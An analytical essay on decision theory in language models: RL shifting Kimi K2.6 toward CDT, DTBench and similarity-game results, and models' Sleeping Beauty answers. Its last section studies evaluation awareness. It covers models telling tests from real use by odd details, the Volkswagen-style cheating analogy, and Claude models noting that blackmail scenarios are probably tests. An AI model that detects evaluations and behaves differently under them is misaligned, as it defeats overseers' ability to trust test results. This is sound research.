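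### When a trained choice became a general opinion

The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on how far such reasoning spreads. Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, played 32 versions of a game against another instance of itself. In one version, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must hold its price or slash it. If both hold, each earns 1 point, and if both slash, each earns 0. If only one slashes, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Compared with slashing, holding lowers a stall's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2.

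In a sample from the first training step, the model writes that slashing pays better whatever the other stall does. It then adds that the other vendor has the same weights and is reading the same sheet, and decides to hold. The sample contains both the argument for CDT and the argument against it, and training can change which one determines the model's choice.

For each prompt, the experimenters drew 16 samples and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced each sample by its score minus the group's average. If 8 samples hold and 8 slash, those that slash average about 1.07 points and those that hold about −0.07. The group average is 0.5, so the update makes slashing, and the reasoning that led to it, more probable. If all 16 samples hold, they all score 1 and the update changes nothing.

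This training lowers the model's own earnings. If every instance holds with probability p, each earns p points on average, so the ex ante value rises by 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. The change in the instance's own choice lowers its earnings by 1, while the change in the other instance's choice raises them by 2. The update reflects only the loss, because it compares samples that face nearly the same opponents. Bell and colleagues' learners missed the predictor's response in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

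After 70 steps, the experimenters asked the model which decision theory is correct. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also asked it 130 multiple-choice questions about attitudes to decision theory. On 24, its answer changed from the one only EDT supports to the one only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. Of those 24 questions, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others join in), and 3 were abstract.

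The new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, the model said no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Even after training, mentioning the forum was enough to make the model include the case for cooperating in its reasoning.

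The experimenters chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in realistic multi-agent training, though there may be far more of that training, and they think developers might easily override the effect. The result shows that training on a narrow set of choices can shift a model's general views about decisions, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens in commercial models.

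Developers could instead reward each instance with the total for both stalls. Holding then adds 1 to the total whatever the other stall does, because the stall that holds loses 1 and the other gains 2. But an agent that follows CDT and values the total would also hold, so this reward doesn't teach EDT in particular. Commenters under the post disagree about what a model would learn from this reward. One expects the model to favour EDT and related theories, because these are the main views in its training text that support cooperating. Another thinks the model could learn to work out what its developer would want, which would make its copies work well together without changing how it reasons about anything else.

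A model's earlier training may also lead it to favour EDT. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly, so its own choice is evidence about what they will do. It reasons in line with EDT and can cooperate with a copy of itself. Standard reinforcement learning treats the agent as separate from the world it predicts, and the classical theory for such agents recommends defecting.

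A language model goes through both kinds of training. It first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then trains the same network further. Meulemans and colleagues, however, study idealized agents, and their guarantee that an agent's predictions become accurate holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the true world, with the agent in it. An agent facing an insurer's replays, which its builders never imagined, might not meet that condition.

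### Do trained agents have beliefs about where they are?

An agent can use something like a belief without writing it down. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik and co-authors (2020) trained networks with memory on many small prediction and gambling problems drawn from a known distribution. The weights stayed fixed within each problem, so the network could adapt only by updating its memory. Researchers can calculate how an ideal Bayesian agent would act on these problems. The trained networks behaved almost identically to that agent, and their internal states corresponded closely to its beliefs.

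*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a more general result. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its policy alone. The proof has the agent choose between goals, such as having a certain action succeed at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, its policy treats the action as having roughly a 30% chance of success. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results.

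Neither paper shows what an agent believes about its location. Mikulik and co-authors' networks go through each problem once and remember what has happened in it, so no two moments in a problem look the same to them. Richens and co-authors assume that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which removes the uncertainty that defines a self-locating situation. Their theorem would lead one to expect a capable agent to have an excellent model of a coin, a bookmaker and five awakenings, but an agent with that model could still reason as either a halfer or a thirder.

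### What the tests of language models measure

The attitude questions in the Kimi experiment come from DTBench, which Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench contains 537 handwritten questions about Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents do. 407 of the questions, such as those about what EDT recommends in a given case, have an objectively correct answer, and the other 130 ask what the model itself would recommend.

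The strongest models have little room to improve on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, answers 98% correctly, while random guessing scores 40%. But knowing what each theory recommends doesn't determine which one a model follows. After its training in the stall game, Kimi K2.6's preferences had moved towards CDT, but the model still answered just under 90% of these questions correctly.

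More capable models tend to favour EDT on the attitude questions, as Oesterheld and co-authors found in 2024 and Anthropic found again when testing Claude Opus 4.7. The questions often can't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure for every place where that procedure runs. When the Kimi experimenters asked directly for a favourite theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples.

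The answers to some of the questions also depend on more than decision theory. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reproduces a question about whether an assistant must warn a user after noticing that her program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. The post points out that a model could also say no for reasons unrelated to its preferred theory.

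*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested models' choices rather than their stated opinions. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. Each model made ten choices at each similarity level.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and reaches "always" at a similarity of 60–80% |
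| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

Most of these models therefore act roughly as EDT recommends, and their written reasoning usually presents cooperation as the choice that benefits them most. GPT 5.4 mini tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defects even at 100%. Kimi K2.6 always cooperates at 100%, so the 70 steps of training in the stall game worked against its existing tendency to cooperate.

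Even a model that reasons in the style of EDT needs a further assumption to act. Suppose the payoffs are those of the stall game, and the model treats the similarity score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If it assumes that the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so it cooperates when s is above 50%. If it assumes that the other player otherwise does the opposite, defecting is worth 2(1 − s), so it cooperates only when s is above 75%. The score doesn't determine which assumption is right, and Kundu and colleagues found both in the models' reasoning, though the first was much more common.

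They also formalize a case where, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with a given probability. When that probability is 1, a shared strategy is stable only if no other shared strategy would earn more. An agent that computes the whole policy meets the same standard. When the probability is 0.95 in a two-player game, any stable shared strategy earns less than the best one by at most 5% of the payoff range, which is 0.15 points in the stall game.

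That guarantee holds only if the score measures a real connection between the players' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of this apparent EDT reasoning may therefore be a reaction to the word "similarity". A model that reacts this way could cooperate with a stranger who merely claims to resemble it.

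Kundu and colleagues also asked models to read other players' reasoning and judge how similar they were to those players. The models consistently rated themselves as highly similar, even to different models. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whom they cite, find that cooperation depends more on whether a model expects the other player to reason the same way than on whether the two are the same model. These findings are relevant to which positions an agent counts as its own, but in all these games each player knows which player it is.

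### Stated answers to Sleeping Beauty

The blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports asking seven language models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, for their personal answers to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem. All seven answered 1/3 to the first and took only the opaque box in the second. The post describes this as an exploration, with few prompts and levels of confidence that changed with the wording. Claude sometimes switched to double halving, with 55% confidence, after reading and discussing arguments for it.

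If a model is a thirder and follows EDT, it has one of the two pairings that fail, and would wrongly decline the bet at N = 5 and b = 10. But taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that a model follows EDT, because FDT also recommends it, and CDT can too if the agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation.

Some of the models' answers to two follow-up questions make it less likely that they follow simple EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Simple EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Every model that gave an answer chose to smoke. The other question reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, with $1,000 still in the other box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for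 taking both. DeepSeek and Grok both did this calculation, but only DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes. Grok still took one.

A model's stated view may also reflect what the questioner seems to want to hear. One commenter under the Kimi post argues that people who bring up FDT usually like it, so a model that names FDT may only be matching their preference. Kimi K2.6 changed its answer when the question mentioned LessWrong, which fits this explanation, although a model could also treat the views of a thoughtful group as evidence.

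No published test appears to measure how language models choose in self-locating situations. Such a test would give a model the bets, the coloured rooms and the game with two copies, vary N and the payoffs, and score its choices. The four problems in the first table would be a start, since each of the table's five rows has a different pattern of answers. Even a clear pattern would describe the model's behaviour only on these problems and with the prompts tested.

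### Is this a test or the real thing?

The self-locating question that language models face most often is whether the current session is a test, part of training or real use. Even if the developer has told the model everything about how it runs tests, the model can still be unsure which kind of session it is in. Some tests depend on that uncertainty. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and made some diesel cars run more cleanly during them. To prevent similar cheating by an AI agent, the agent must be unable to distinguish a simulation from reality and must forget whether it has been in one before.

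Halving and thirding can give very different answers here. Suppose a developer tests a model in one session. A regulator then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to allow its release, and a released model handles 99 real sessions that look just like the test. The expected number of test sessions is 1 and the expected number of real ones is 49.5, so a thirder gives a probability of about 2% that the current session is the test. A halfer gives probability 1/2 to no release, in which case the only session is the test, and 1/2 to release, in which case the test is one of 100 sessions, so the halfer's probability that the current session is the test is 50.5%.

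Now suppose that in each session, the model sees what looks like a theft from a company's accounts and can freeze them. A freeze is worth 1 in a real session and −10 in the test, where it counts as an unauthorized act. Always freezing has an ex ante value of 49.5 − 10, or 39.5. A thirder who follows CDT values freezing at about 0.78 and a halfer who follows EDT values it at 39.5, so both freeze the accounts. A halfer who follows CDT values it at −4.56 and doesn't freeze them.

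If the regulator releases only models that pass the test, the probability that a model is being tested also depends on its policy. For a model that passes with probability g, a thirder's credence in being tested is 1/(1 + 99g). This is 1% if the model always passes and 100% if it always fails, because a model that always fails never reaches a real user.

Tests and real sessions rarely look identical. Suppose an odd detail, such as an obviously invented company name, appears in 90% of tests and 1% of real sessions. A thirder in the coin-toss example who sees this detail raises its credence that it is being tested from 2% to about 65%. With these payoffs, it would stop freezing accounts, although about a third of the sessions with that detail are real.

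Developers have found that models often notice such details. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic explains why it left out the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used three extreme scenarios to see whether the model would resort to blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. In all three, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also suspected this when it didn't write it down, and did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real case.

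Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded. The model does not always put this into words, so Anthropic also looked for it in the network's internal activity and found that awareness of a grader increases during training and is lower in deployment settings.

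This comes closer than Mikulik's or Richens's work to showing that a trained agent has an internal estimate of its position. It doesn't show whether the estimate behaves like a probability, or whether it weights sessions, as a thirder would, or histories, as a halfer would. A network could also respond to signs of a test without combining them with any estimate of how common tests are.

We can't rely on training to get that estimate right. Every session rewarded in training is graded, so a model never loses reward for being certain that it is being graded. Real sessions that the developer doesn't score have no weight in the update, just as the "restored from a backup" message had none for the absent-minded driver. The drop in deployment settings suggests that the model can partly distinguish real sessions from graded ones. But if a real session looks like a test, the model may act on the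 suspicion that it is being graded, which was correct in every session that earned it a reward.
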